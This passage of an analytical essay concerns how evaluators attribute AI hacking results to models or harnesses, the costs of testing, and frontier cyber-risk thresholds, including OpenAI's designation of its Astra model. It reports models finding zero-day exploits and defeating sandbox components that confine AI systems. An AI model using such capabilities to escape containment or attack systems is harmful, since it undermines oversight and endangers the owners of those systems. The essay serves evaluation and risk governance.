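Here *p* is the chance that model *m* in harness *h* solves task *j*, *μ* is the overall level, *aₘ* is the model's effect, *cₕ* is the harness's effect and *gₘₕ* is their interaction. *uⱼ* is how easy the task is, and *vₘₕⱼ* allows a particular pairing of model and harness to be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Refitting the equation at other budgets shows whether the effects grow or shrink as the budget increases.

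This is a *mixed-effects model*. It estimates a separate value for each model and harness, but treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. Defence testers use the same method when a system's performance changes from day to day and they want to generalise beyond the few days they tested, as Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains.

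In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how difficult each question was and how much each source of variation mattered. They also distinguish a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST, evaluators often report a plain average without stating which they mean. A claim that harnesses matter more than models in hacking is about the wider population of hacking tasks, so its margin of error has to include the variation between tasks.

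Testers can leave out some combinations of model and harness. To compare two models in two harnesses, they need only four cells of the table. They can also run cheap models in every harness and an expensive model in only two.

Larger savings are possible when many arguments vary. If each of the five arguments of *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*) has two settings, there are 32 combinations, but testing a well-chosen 16 is enough to estimate every argument's effect and every interaction between two arguments. This works only if interactions among three or more arguments are negligible, which is risky to assume for hacking tests because a debugger (*t*) may help only a strong model with a large budget.

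### What the experiment would cost

Consider three models in three harnesses, with 40 tasks and five attempts at each. That makes

3 × 3 × 40 × 5 = 1,800 runs

The experiment would cost about $18,000 if each run cost about $10, the AI Security Institute's average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the institute's maximum of $60 a run, it would cost $108,000. Neither figure includes paying the engineers who connect each model to each harness or the people who read the logs.

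Whether 1,800 runs are enough depends on the size of the effect. For *J* tasks with *r* attempts at each, the standard error of one interaction, in percentage points divided by 100, is roughly

√(*τ*²/*J* + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/(*Jr*))

where *τ* is how much the true interaction varies from task to task. The 4 is there because an interaction combines four scores. With success rates near 50% and an assumed *τ* of 0.3, the 95% margins of error are:

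| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Cost at $10 per run | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1,800 | $18,000 | ±17 points |
| 40 | 10 | 3,600 | $36,000 | ±14 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3,600 | $36,000 | ±12 points |

The smallest of these experiments would easily detect an interaction of −50 points. For the same money, adding new tasks is better than making more attempts at the old ones. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points would require about 230 tasks. Testing all nine combinations on them would take around 10,000 runs and cost about $100,000, while testing four would cost about $46,000.

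Few hacking benchmarks are that large, although ExploitGym is. The shortage is worse for cyber ranges, because each one takes so much work to build. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has 15 internal ranges and reports whether a model completes each within 16 attempts. If *τ* were 0.3 on these ranges too, having only 15 of them would leave a margin of ±15 points even with unlimited attempts.

Tuning a custom harness also uses up tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and saving the rest for the final test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU. Under that split, a benchmark of 40 tasks would leave 8 to 12 for the final test. With ten tasks and five attempts at each, the margin grows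 to ±33 points.

### Combining benchmarks that others have run

Using published scores to separate the contributions takes less work than running an experiment but is less direct. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

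The cyber index is a modified version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which treats a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(*sₖ*(*Cₘ* − *Dₖ*))

where *Cₘ* is the model's capability, *Dₖ* is the benchmark's difficulty, *sₖ* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because models overlap across benchmarks, the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

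The equation has no term for the harness, so the other terms absorb its effect. If everyone uses the same harness on a benchmark, a good one makes the benchmark look easier and lowers *Dₖ*. This distorts the comparison between models very little if the harness helps them all about equally. But if each developer tests its own models in its own harness, a good harness raises *Cₘ*, and its effect is wrongly attributed to the model. Adding more benchmarks won't correct this if developers use their own harnesses on those too.

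According to Epoch AI's notes, OpenAI changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI entered the old and new results as separate sets. This is sensible because it keeps a change in the test's difficulty from being mistaken for a change in the models' capability. For CyberGym, Epoch AI took most scores from a public leaderboard and added others from developers' documents. Anthropic first reported 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI entered 74%, based on a later note from Anthropic. The model was the same, so the 7-point difference must come from something else, such as the harness, the budget or the grading.

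The benchmarks also count success differently. Most use the average result of a single attempt, but Anthropic's test on smart contracts counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, and OpenAI's ranges do the same with 16 attempts. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better of two results for each task, one with extra prompts to keep the model going and one without. These choices do little damage if they apply to every model on a benchmark, but they matter more if some models gain much more from repeated attempts than others.

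The index could help separate the contributions of models and harnesses if more benchmarks published results for the same model in several harnesses. Epoch AI could then add a harness term to the equation. It could already check whether models score higher than the index predicts on their own developers' tests and lower on outsiders' tests. That pattern would suggest that developers' harnesses, or their tuning, account for part of the measured capability.

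### What to report

Most readers will never run a crossed experiment, so they depend on what testers publish. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked well-known papers for details such as the harness, the inference settings and the cost. They did so because papers with the same benchmark and model name reported different scores, and readers often could not tell whether the harness, the settings or a different selection of tasks caused the difference.

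Developers have the same problem. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that developers' results are difficult to compare because they use different harnesses and elicitation methods (ways of getting the best performance from a model). The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and does not propose a common harness.

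A fuller report could follow two of Schloegel and colleagues' fuzzing recommendations that are especially useful for attribution. The first is to report how much code the starting inputs cover before fuzzing begins, so that nobody credits the fuzzer with that coverage. The second is to run established fuzzers on the same new targets, in case they find the bugs too. In an AI test, the equivalents are a run without a model and a run with an older model.

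The table compares such a list with the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science:

| What to report | Does the guidance ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, reasoning effort and safeguards | Yes |
| Harness version, code, prompts and limits | Partly: prompts and the version of the evaluation code |
| Tools and information supplied, and the score without a model | No |
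| Tokens, money, time and tool calls, including preparation | Partly: reasoning effort and number of attempts |
| Which tasks served for tuning and which for the final score | Yes |
| Number of attempts and margin of error | Yes |
| How testers checked the oracle and looked for shortcuts | Yes |
| The same model in a general-purpose harness | No |
| An older model in the same harness | Partly: it suggests human or AI baselines |
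| Results with each harness component replaced | No |
| Full logs | Yes |
| Refusals, possible memorisation and signs that the model noticed the test | Mostly |

The gaps are mainly in the rows about the harness. This is partly deliberate, because the guidance excludes tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For harness design, it refers readers to other sources, including a NIST draft of voluntary recommendations on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, says the draft covers agent systems as well as language models.

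The international guidance recommends that evaluators record every change they make while tuning a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. For a custom harness, this record would be close to an ablation, but it has the same weakness as the two-by-two example. If memory and retries fix some of the same failures, the record will attribute those fixes to whichever the evaluator adds first.

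Once the harness is finished, a tester can correct for this by replacing one component at a time and leaving the others in place. For five components, 40 tasks and five attempts per task, that takes 1,000 extra runs, or about $10,000 at the institute's average cost per run. The results would show what each component still contributes to the final harness. If two components do the same work, replacing either one may barely change the score, so the tester should also replace both together before calling them unnecessary.

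## What a result obtained without a custom harness shows

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who ran the search, wrote that they had not provided "a custom harness that would have given it specialized knowledge" about finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that the model had needed "little to no prompting". The result suggests that finding serious bugs with this model takes very little engineering, though it doesn't show that the model did the work by itself. For defenders, the low engineering requirement may matter more.

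### The search and what came after it

The researchers put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. The model could use Python, standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but had no special instructions for using them. It found possible bugs, which then went through several checks.

The researchers monitored the programs for crashes and used sanitizers to catch memory errors that don't cause crashes. They focused on memory-corruption bugs because these are relatively easy to confirm. The model then critiqued the remaining crashes, removed duplicates and re-ranked the rest. Finally, people validated each vulnerability. Anthropic's security researchers checked the early ones, and outside researchers joined as the number grew.

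The 500 bugs are those that passed three checks: crash detection, which is the oracle; the model's critique, which is part of the harness; and human validation, which belongs to neither the model nor the harness. These checks could not add a bug that the search had missed, so the search did find all 500. But the report doesn't give the number of crashes that went into the checks, so the model could have been right nine times in ten or one time in a hundred.

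In the first of three worked examples, the model looked for bugs in GhostScript, which processes PDF files. It tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It then read the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for places where the same mistake remained. In OpenSC, a smart-card tool, both methods failed again, and the model found a bug by searching for functions that programmers often misuse. The bug in CGIF, a GIF library, depended on an unusual case in the compression method, so a fuzzer could have run every line and branch of the library without triggering it.

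The fuzzers missed all three bugs, but some of the bugs are stronger evidence than others that fuzzing couldn't have found them. Existing fuzzers rarely reached the vulnerable line in OpenSC, so a better fuzz target might have exposed the bug. The CGIF bug is stronger evidence because better coverage alone would not have been enough to find it. In GhostScript, the change history provided a clue that the current code alone would not have, so part of the credit belongs to the information, *i*.

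Carlini and colleagues chose the examples to show the advantages of language models over other tools, so we can't infer from them how many of the other bugs came from a fuzzer that the model had started. We would need the logs to find out, because a list of available tools doesn't show which ones the model used. Cloudflare, for example, connected a code scanner to its own harness, but its bug-hunting agents never used it in a month of runs.

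### What the report leaves out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 refers readers back to the February report for vulnerability discovery at scale. Accounts of two other searches with the same model are more helpful. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Firefox. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) covers a talk by Nicholas Carlini about a search of the Linux kernel.

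| Missing from the February report | What the other accounts supply |
|---|---|
| Projects searched, apart from the three examples | No list |
| Number of runs | Nearly 6,000 files scanned in Firefox |
| Tokens or cost | About $4,000 for exploit writing on Firefox, nothing for searches |
| Prompts | The short prompt from the kernel search |
| Findings before the final count | 112 reports on Firefox, including 22 vulnerabilities |
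| Earlier models in the same set-up | A comparison on the kernel, without counts |
| Fuzzers alone at equal cost | Nothing |

The Firefox search comes closest to showing how often the model succeeds. The model found about one vulnerability per 270 files, and about one high-severity vulnerability per 430. Firefox is unusually well tested, so the rate was probably higher in some of the projects where the model found the 500 vulnerabilities.

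The total of 500 vulnerabilities is weak evidence of efficiency without the number of runs. Suppose each run cost $20, roughly the average in Anthropic's later search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview. Each vulnerability would then have cost $200 if the search took 5,000 runs, or $20,000 if it took 500,000. Both are compatible with the February report, but a small criminal group could afford a steady supply of such bugs only at the lower price.

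The kernel search offers the most useful comparison. Carlini wrote a loop that started Claude Code on one source file after another with the same short prompt. According to InfoQ, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which were eight and six months old, found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 found. If only the model changed, the model must account for the difference. However, Carlini had identified only five kernel vulnerabilities by then and still had several hundred crashes to validate. A comparison based on five bugs would be very uncertain, and one based on unvalidated crashes could include duplicates and false reports.

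The system card also compares the models on 37 of Cybench's 40 puzzles. On average, Opus 4.6 solved 93% of them on the first attempt, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence of a better model, though on puzzles with known answers rather than on new bugs.

The card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found several previously unknown vulnerabilities while testing Opus 4.6 for a week, using tens of millions of tokens. This is outside evidence for Anthropic's main claim. But the Center also tested how well the model assisted experts, and the card doesn't say whether the experts helped find these vulnerabilities.

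### What follows from a success

Let *h*₀ be the general-purpose harness in a test. With the same tools, information and budget, the best possible harness must do at least as well:

max over *h* of *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*) ≥ *S*(*m*, *h*₀, *t*, *i*, *b*)

This is true by definition, because *h*₀ is one of the harnesses the maximum is taken over. A validated success is therefore a lower bound on what the model can achieve, and no later experiment can lower it.

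But the same inequality holds if *h*₀ is a custom harness that took a year to build. Success in any harness is a lower bound on success in the best one, so the words "without a custom harness" add nothing to this part of the argument. They matter for a second inequality. Let *E*(*h*) be the engineering effort needed to build harness *h*, and let *s* be the level of success in the test:

min {*E*(*h*) : *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*) ≥ *s*} ≤ *E*(*h*₀)

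The easiest harness that reaches *s* takes no more effort to build than the one that did. If someone assembled that harness in an afternoon, an attacker with the same model, tools, information and budget needs at most an afternoon to build one that also reaches *s*. Defenders then can't count on a shortage of people who can build elaborate harnesses.

This limit on effort applies only to what the test measured. The February search counted vulnerabilities, but an attacker also needs a way to exploit them. Ben Asher and colleagues got only two exploits for the Firefox bugs from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts, even without the browser's sandbox. The limit also applies only if the attacker has the same budget as the February search, which the report doesn't give.

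Neither inequality compares two models. The kernel search did compare models in one simple harness, but it can't show that the older ones would have failed in a better harness. Showing that requires testing older models in good harnesses. Vidoc Security used Opus 4.6, the older model, in an open-source coding agent and found the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs that Mythos Preview had found.

Vidoc supplied the right file, so the two achievements aren't equal, and Aisle's test gave its small models even more help. The evidence favours Mythos Preview more clearly on exploit writing. Carlini and colleagues report that an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD bug only with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none.

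### Why a failure shows much less

If a model fails in a general-purpose harness, the first inequality implies only that its score with the best harness is at least zero. The failure is still some evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often general-purpose harnesses fail where a better one would succeed.

Let *q* be the chance that the model fails in the general-purpose harness even though a better harness would let it succeed. A failure then multiplies the odds that no harness would work by

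1/*q*

If *q* is 0.5, the odds double. If *q* is 0.9, they rise by only 11%, and the tester has learned almost nothing.

The OpenBSD bug shows that *q* can be high. Opus 4.6 missed the bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs in Claude Code but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, which used a different agent and divided the file into chunks. If the two set-ups were equally good, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs would be 1 in 165, though the companies may have graded answers differently. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security researcher, cites Semgrep's test as evidence that public models couldn't find Mythos Preview's bugs under similar conditions. A reader who saw only that test would have badly underestimated Opus 4.6.

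The system card contains a similar case outside hacking. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make low-level code run faster. Its best speed-up was 190-fold in the standard harness and 427-fold in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40. A tester with only the standard harness would have placed the model's best result just below the 8-hour mark, even though the model could pass the 40-hour mark in the experimental harness.

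Scores also vary between general-purpose harnesses. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic measured 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in the Terminus-2 harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. A failure is more informative when testers have tried several harnesses with large budgets, because each serious attempt to make the model succeed lowers *q*.

### What counts as "custom"

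The February report uses "custom" for a harness that gives the model specialised knowledge about finding vulnerabilities. The definition used so far is broader, because it also covers a harness tuned for the task that contains no such knowledge. Both definitions clearly include Cloudflare's harness and exclude unmodified Claude Code, but other cases are harder to classify.

A general coding agent with planning and sub-agents is not custom under either definition, but it can still contain a lot of engineering, so a result obtained without a custom harness may still have involved a substantial one. Testers can also use such an agent in a custom way. In Vidoc's experiment, the staff decided to look for bugs by dividing the FreeBSD file into chunks, and the model chose the 42 chunks. Their workflow is therefore custom in the broader sense, although they ran it in a general-purpose agent.

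The Mythos Preview search included a prompt that ranks files by risk. Files that could not contain a vulnerability, such as those that only define constants, get the lowest rating, and files that might process raw data from the internet or check users' identities get the highest. These criteria use elementary security knowledge, so the ranking is mildly custom under both definitions. Carlini's kernel loop used no ranking and went through every file. It gave the model no specialised knowledge, but Carlini wrote it to find bugs, so it is custom only in the broader sense. It is only a few lines long, which shows that a custom harness can take almost no effort to write.

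A long set of instructions can serve as a harness without new software. Cloudflare's original 450 lines of instructions took an ordinary agent session through seven phases, from mapping the code to rechecking each finding. Most phases later became separate stages of its harness, and Cloudflare kept the attack scenarios and bug types in the prompts nearly unchanged. Someone who looked only at the software would call the first version general and the second custom, although both contain much the same knowledge.

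A harness that the model wrote for itself is easier to classify if we know when it was written and who chose it. If the model writes scripts during a run, within the run's budget, they are part of what the model can do in a general-purpose harness. Cloudflare's agents do something similar when they invent new categories of attack for a particular repository. But if a model wrote the harness in advance and its developers kept the version with the best test scores, as happened with GCAI, the harness is custom.

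The system card describes a less clear case, in which Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. Repairing a broken tool isn't tuning, but a model could easily make other changes that happen to suit it.

What a model can do with a bare terminal depends partly on what is installed. For Anthropic's hacking puzzles, Opus 4.6 had a code editor and a tool for managing several terminal sessions, both running in Kali Linux, which comes with security tools. The general harness therefore gave the model access to specialised tools. An attacker can download Kali for free, so relying on it barely changes the effort required, but it matters when someone credits the result to the model alone.

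Testers should report how long the harness took to build, what security knowledge its prompts contain, and whether anyone tuned it on the targets, because a single word such as "custom" can't convey these details. The February report describes only the security knowledge in the prompts, and only in general terms.

### How Anthropic's set-up developed

Anthropic has since published a harness that other organisations can adapt. *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (Yan, 2026) explains the approach behind it, which Anthropic developed while working with dozens of organisations.

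| | February, Opus 4.6 | April, Mythos Preview | Approach behind the published harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Not named | Claude Code | Separate agents for separate stages |
| Choice of code | Not stated | The model ranks files, and each run gets one | A written threat model guides the search |
| Knowledge of the target | The project's code and history | The project's code | Also internal documents and interviews with staff |
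| Model's check on findings | Critique and removal of duplicates | A fresh copy reviews each report | An independent agent tries to disprove each finding, using a working exploit where possible |
| Patches | People wrote the first ones | Not part of the search | The model writes them, tests check them and a person approves them |

The first two set-ups may be more alike than they appear in the table. In April, Carlini and colleagues said they had used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches for vulnerabilities. If that includes the February search, then the search described as having "no custom harness" used a file ranking, many parallel copies of the model and a final reviewer. Of these steps, the February report mentions only the review. The steps are simple, but a reader who tried to repeat the search with one prompt for a whole project would probably find far fewer bugs.

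The published harness is custom under both definitions, but this doesn't contradict the February result. By mid-2026, Anthropic thought that finding vulnerabilities had become fairly easy and that the bottleneck was checking, prioritising and patching them. Its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,000 candidates, 6,200 of them rated high or critical. At the time of the count, Anthropic had reported 1,600 to maintainers, who had patched about 100. Much of the harness exists to deal with this backlog. An attacker needs only one bug that works, and doesn't have to write patches or keep maintainers' trust.

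The harness also makes the findings more accurate. Yan says several teams raised the share of true findings to 90% by writing down a threat model, a document about what an attacker might want and how they could get it. Another team reached almost 100% after letting the model query the running system and read its logs. Yan gives no counts or earlier rates for these teams, so we can't calculate the gain. Part of the improvement also comes from information that only defenders have, since an outside attacker couldn't interview the target's engineers or read its internal logs.

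Once anyone can download a custom harness, *E*(*h*) for the next user is only the time needed to install and adapt it. A result obtained with that harness can then be almost as informative about the effort an attacker needs as one obtained with a general coding agent.

### The case for simple set-ups

A simple set-up is cheap to reproduce. Vidoc needed only public models and an open-source agent, and scanning each file cost no more than $30. Other people seem to be finding bugs easily too. InfoQ quotes the Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau as saying that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct. We don't know which harnesses these people used, but it's unlikely that most of them built elaborate ones. The February search is harder to repeat because Anthropic didn't publish its prompts or a list of projects.

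Simple set-ups also come close to what an unskilled user would do. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is more direct evidence about unskilled users than any search by security researchers. But they don't say how many of these overnight runs found nothing, and an engineer at an AI company is not a typical novice.

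Outside users also face obstacles that Anthropic's researchers may not have faced. With Opus 4.6, the company introduced probes, which measure activity inside the model to detect misuse, and said it might block malicious requests. An attacker would have to get past these safeguards as well as build a harness.

A simple harness also leaves less room for tuning. Nobody can have fitted a general coding agent to a bug that was unknown when they built it. Evaluators can reuse the same short prompt for each new model, which makes comparisons between generations more reliable. Elaborate prompts can go out of date. Yan reports cutting prompts by about half with each major model improvement, because newer models need less specific instructions.

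Strong models may lose little with a plain prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Opus 4.6's score rose only from 80.8% to 81.4% when Anthropic added a paragraph telling the model to use its tools heavily, write tests first and look for root causes. Nobody has published the same comparison for vulnerability searches, where advice about what to look for might help more.

The low cost of simple set-ups also makes the missing comparisons affordable. At $20 a run, Anthropic could test the older Opus 4.5 on the same projects with the same prompts 1,000 times for $20,000, and spend the same amount on running fuzzers alone. Together, these comparisons would give a much better estimate of how many of the 500 vulnerabilities could not have been found without the new model.

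## From a test result to a risk threshold

Developers with capability thresholds have to use test results to decide on safeguards. How much judgement this takes depends on the wording of the threshold.

### The thresholds in force

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic handle those threats very differently.

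A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level, if it meets either of two conditions. The *zero-day condition* is that the model can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity level for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Hardened systems are ones with extra defences. The *end-to-end condition* is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

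Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help an attacker gets from the model, compared with having no generative AI.

| | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer judges | The model | "Models or systems" |
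| Human help | None beyond setting the goal | Allowed, since the level measures help to attackers |
| Attacker's skill | Not specified | Not specified |
| Harness in tests | The best available | "Appropriate scaffolding" for systems people are likely to build |

The entry on OpenAI's harness comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which calls for tests that approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model.

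The most important difference is over human help. A model that made skilled attackers ten times faster but still needed their advice would fall short of Critical and might easily reach Google DeepMind's level. However, Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to test for, because uplift depends on who receives it. A novice may gain a great deal from a ready-made harness that an expert could have written in a day. Google DeepMind specifies "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical and biological weapons but names no such group for cyber attacks.

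The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July has no cyber threshold in its main table, which covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says sorts model capabilities into tiers. In the main policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but sets no standard for the harness, though one would be useful. In the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, but thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability.

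### What regulators require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about elicitation than any of the three companies' thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the harness, tools and inference budget or by fine-tuning the model. They must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve, as well as the harness and tools that people are expected to use with the model. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and improvements after the test.

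Under these rules, a test in a bare command loop isn't enough if the relevant attackers can build a better harness. But the code leaves the developer to decide who those attackers are and how good their harnesses might be.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of such risks includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack causes enough deaths or damage. This definition is closer to OpenAI's wording than to Google DeepMind's. The law doesn't prescribe a harness or a level of elicitation, so a developer could comply with fairly weak tests if it described them honestly.

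GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Regulators who start from company practice may inherit its gaps, including the lack of a common standard for harnesses.

### How OpenAI designated Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. While this was still uncertain, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. On September 1, after more tests, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

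The threshold refers to what "the model can" do, but the September announcement described what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The added words may look like a retreat, but a model can't attack anything without a harness. "The model can" has to mean that some combination of harness, tools, information and budget exists with which it succeeds:

there are *h*, *t*, *i* and *b* such that *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*) ≥ *θ*

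where *θ* is the level of success that the threshold requires. The announcement makes this condition explicit.

It doesn't explain how hard it is to get the right tools and access, which defenders need to know. "Access" could mean the target's source code, an internet connection, or a version of the model that refuses less often. The last certainly mattered. OpenAI notes that the results it showed came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a restricted programme for defensive security work, not the default product.

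OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set-up of the most important tests, in which experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. It had each target's source code and builds, and common tools such as debuggers and disassemblers. An attacker with access to an unrestricted Astra could assemble this set-up quite easily if the target's source code is public.

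The budget may be a greater obstacle. Astra needed 29 hours for its first success against the browser and another 12 to finish. If all 64 sub-agents had worked throughout, that would be

64 × (29 + 12) = 2,624 agent-hours

The true figure is probably lower, and OpenAI doesn't give the cost.

OpenAI barred the experts from sharing knowledge or ideas with the model or influencing its direction. They could only supervise it for safety and check its results. But after the first success against the browser, they found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded in the additional 12 hours.

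That request gave Astra a new goal but no help in reaching it, so it doesn't seem to count as human intervention, and the result would still satisfy the zero-day condition. A stricter reader could object that Astra hadn't noticed the missing protections and, without the request, would have stopped with an exploit for the wrong build. The kernel test avoids this objection because OpenAI reports no similar follow-up request. In that test, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities within 12 hours and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

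### Which evidence supports which condition

| Evidence | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-led browser test | Full compromise | Not reported | Zero-day condition, for one hardened system |
| Expert-led kernel test | Full control | Not reported | Zero-day condition, for one hardened system |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Zero-day condition, for individual software components |
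| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | Zero-day condition, for products that are not fully hardened |
| CyScenarioBench | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | End-to-end condition, in simulations |
| SRE-Bench | 99.2% | 68.7% | Analysing compiled programs, a skill useful for both conditions |

OpenAI also cites ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both start from known bugs, so even a perfect score can't satisfy the zero-day condition. Contamination may also have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The newer version of ExploitBench is better evidence because its vulnerabilities, according to the system card, became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra found two zero-days during the test.

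Sandbox Bench is an internal test of the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to confine its models. All but one of its vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra defeated four of five runtimes (programs that execute code), five of fourteen file parsers and one of three proxies that control outgoing traffic. OpenAI says its own systems surround these components with further layers of protection, so defeating one would not be enough to escape.

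The word "many" in the zero-day condition has the weakest support. The expert-led tests covered two hardened systems. Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber, saw successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

These results could conflict with OpenAI's own tests, or the testers may have meant different things by "hardened". The set-ups also differed: Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI let Astra use the web. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets of results. The evidence shows that Astra can defeat some hardened systems on its own, but concluding that it can defeat many of them is a judgement.

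The end-to-end condition has less support. Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, was 59%, 32 percentage points above Sol's. But in Irregular's shorter challenges it evaded detection only 52% of the time, and a real attack on a hardened target would probably depend on that skill. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range is closer to what the condition describes, but the cyber part of the system card doesn't include results from it. Since either condition is enough, the designation rests mainly on the zero-day evidence.

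OpenAI didn't need to work out how much of the success was due to Astra and how much to Codex, because the threshold requires only that the combination works and that the model is part of it. But the question does matter for older models. OpenAI had assessed Sol at the lower level, High, but the system card reports no attempt by Sol on the browser or the kernel with 64 sub-agents and 41 hours. Sol would probably have failed, since it did far worse on the other tests, but success would have shown that an earlier model had already crossed the threshold.

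### Why ruling out is harder

To rule a model in, a developer needs one credible success under the threshold's conditions, or several if the threshold says "many". Later failures can't cancel that success. To rule a model out, the developer has to show that every set-up an attacker might use would fail:

max over *h*, *t*, *i*, *b* of *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*, *b*) < *θ*

Nobody can test every harness, and many that matter don't exist yet, so a developer can only test some good ones and leave a safety margin for the rest.

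The margin may have to be large. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a test, and the developer has decided that 50% would mean the threshold. Earlier evidence gives a rough idea of how far the score could rise without any change to the model:

- A different harness could add 24 percentage points, which is the gap between alias2-mini's worst and best results on Cybench.
- If each doubling of the budget adds 3 points, a fall in token prices to a tenth would add another 10.

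The score could then reach 54%. That estimate is probably too high, because the 24 points partly reflect budget, and a better harness and more tokens may fix the same failures. The 3 points are also invented. Still, a score 30 points below the threshold is not obviously safe.

Small tests make the problem worse. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, but a model that can solve a share *p* of such challenges has a (1 − *p*)⁷ chance of failing seven in a row. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 35%. Astra might therefore be able to solve a third of similar challenges, even in the same harness.

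Refusals can also make a model look weaker than it is. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper bound. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% level that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. The same method would work for cyber tests if refusals were rare. But Sol refused about nine in ten of Kassianik and colleagues' first attempts, so its upper bound would have been close to 100% and almost useless.

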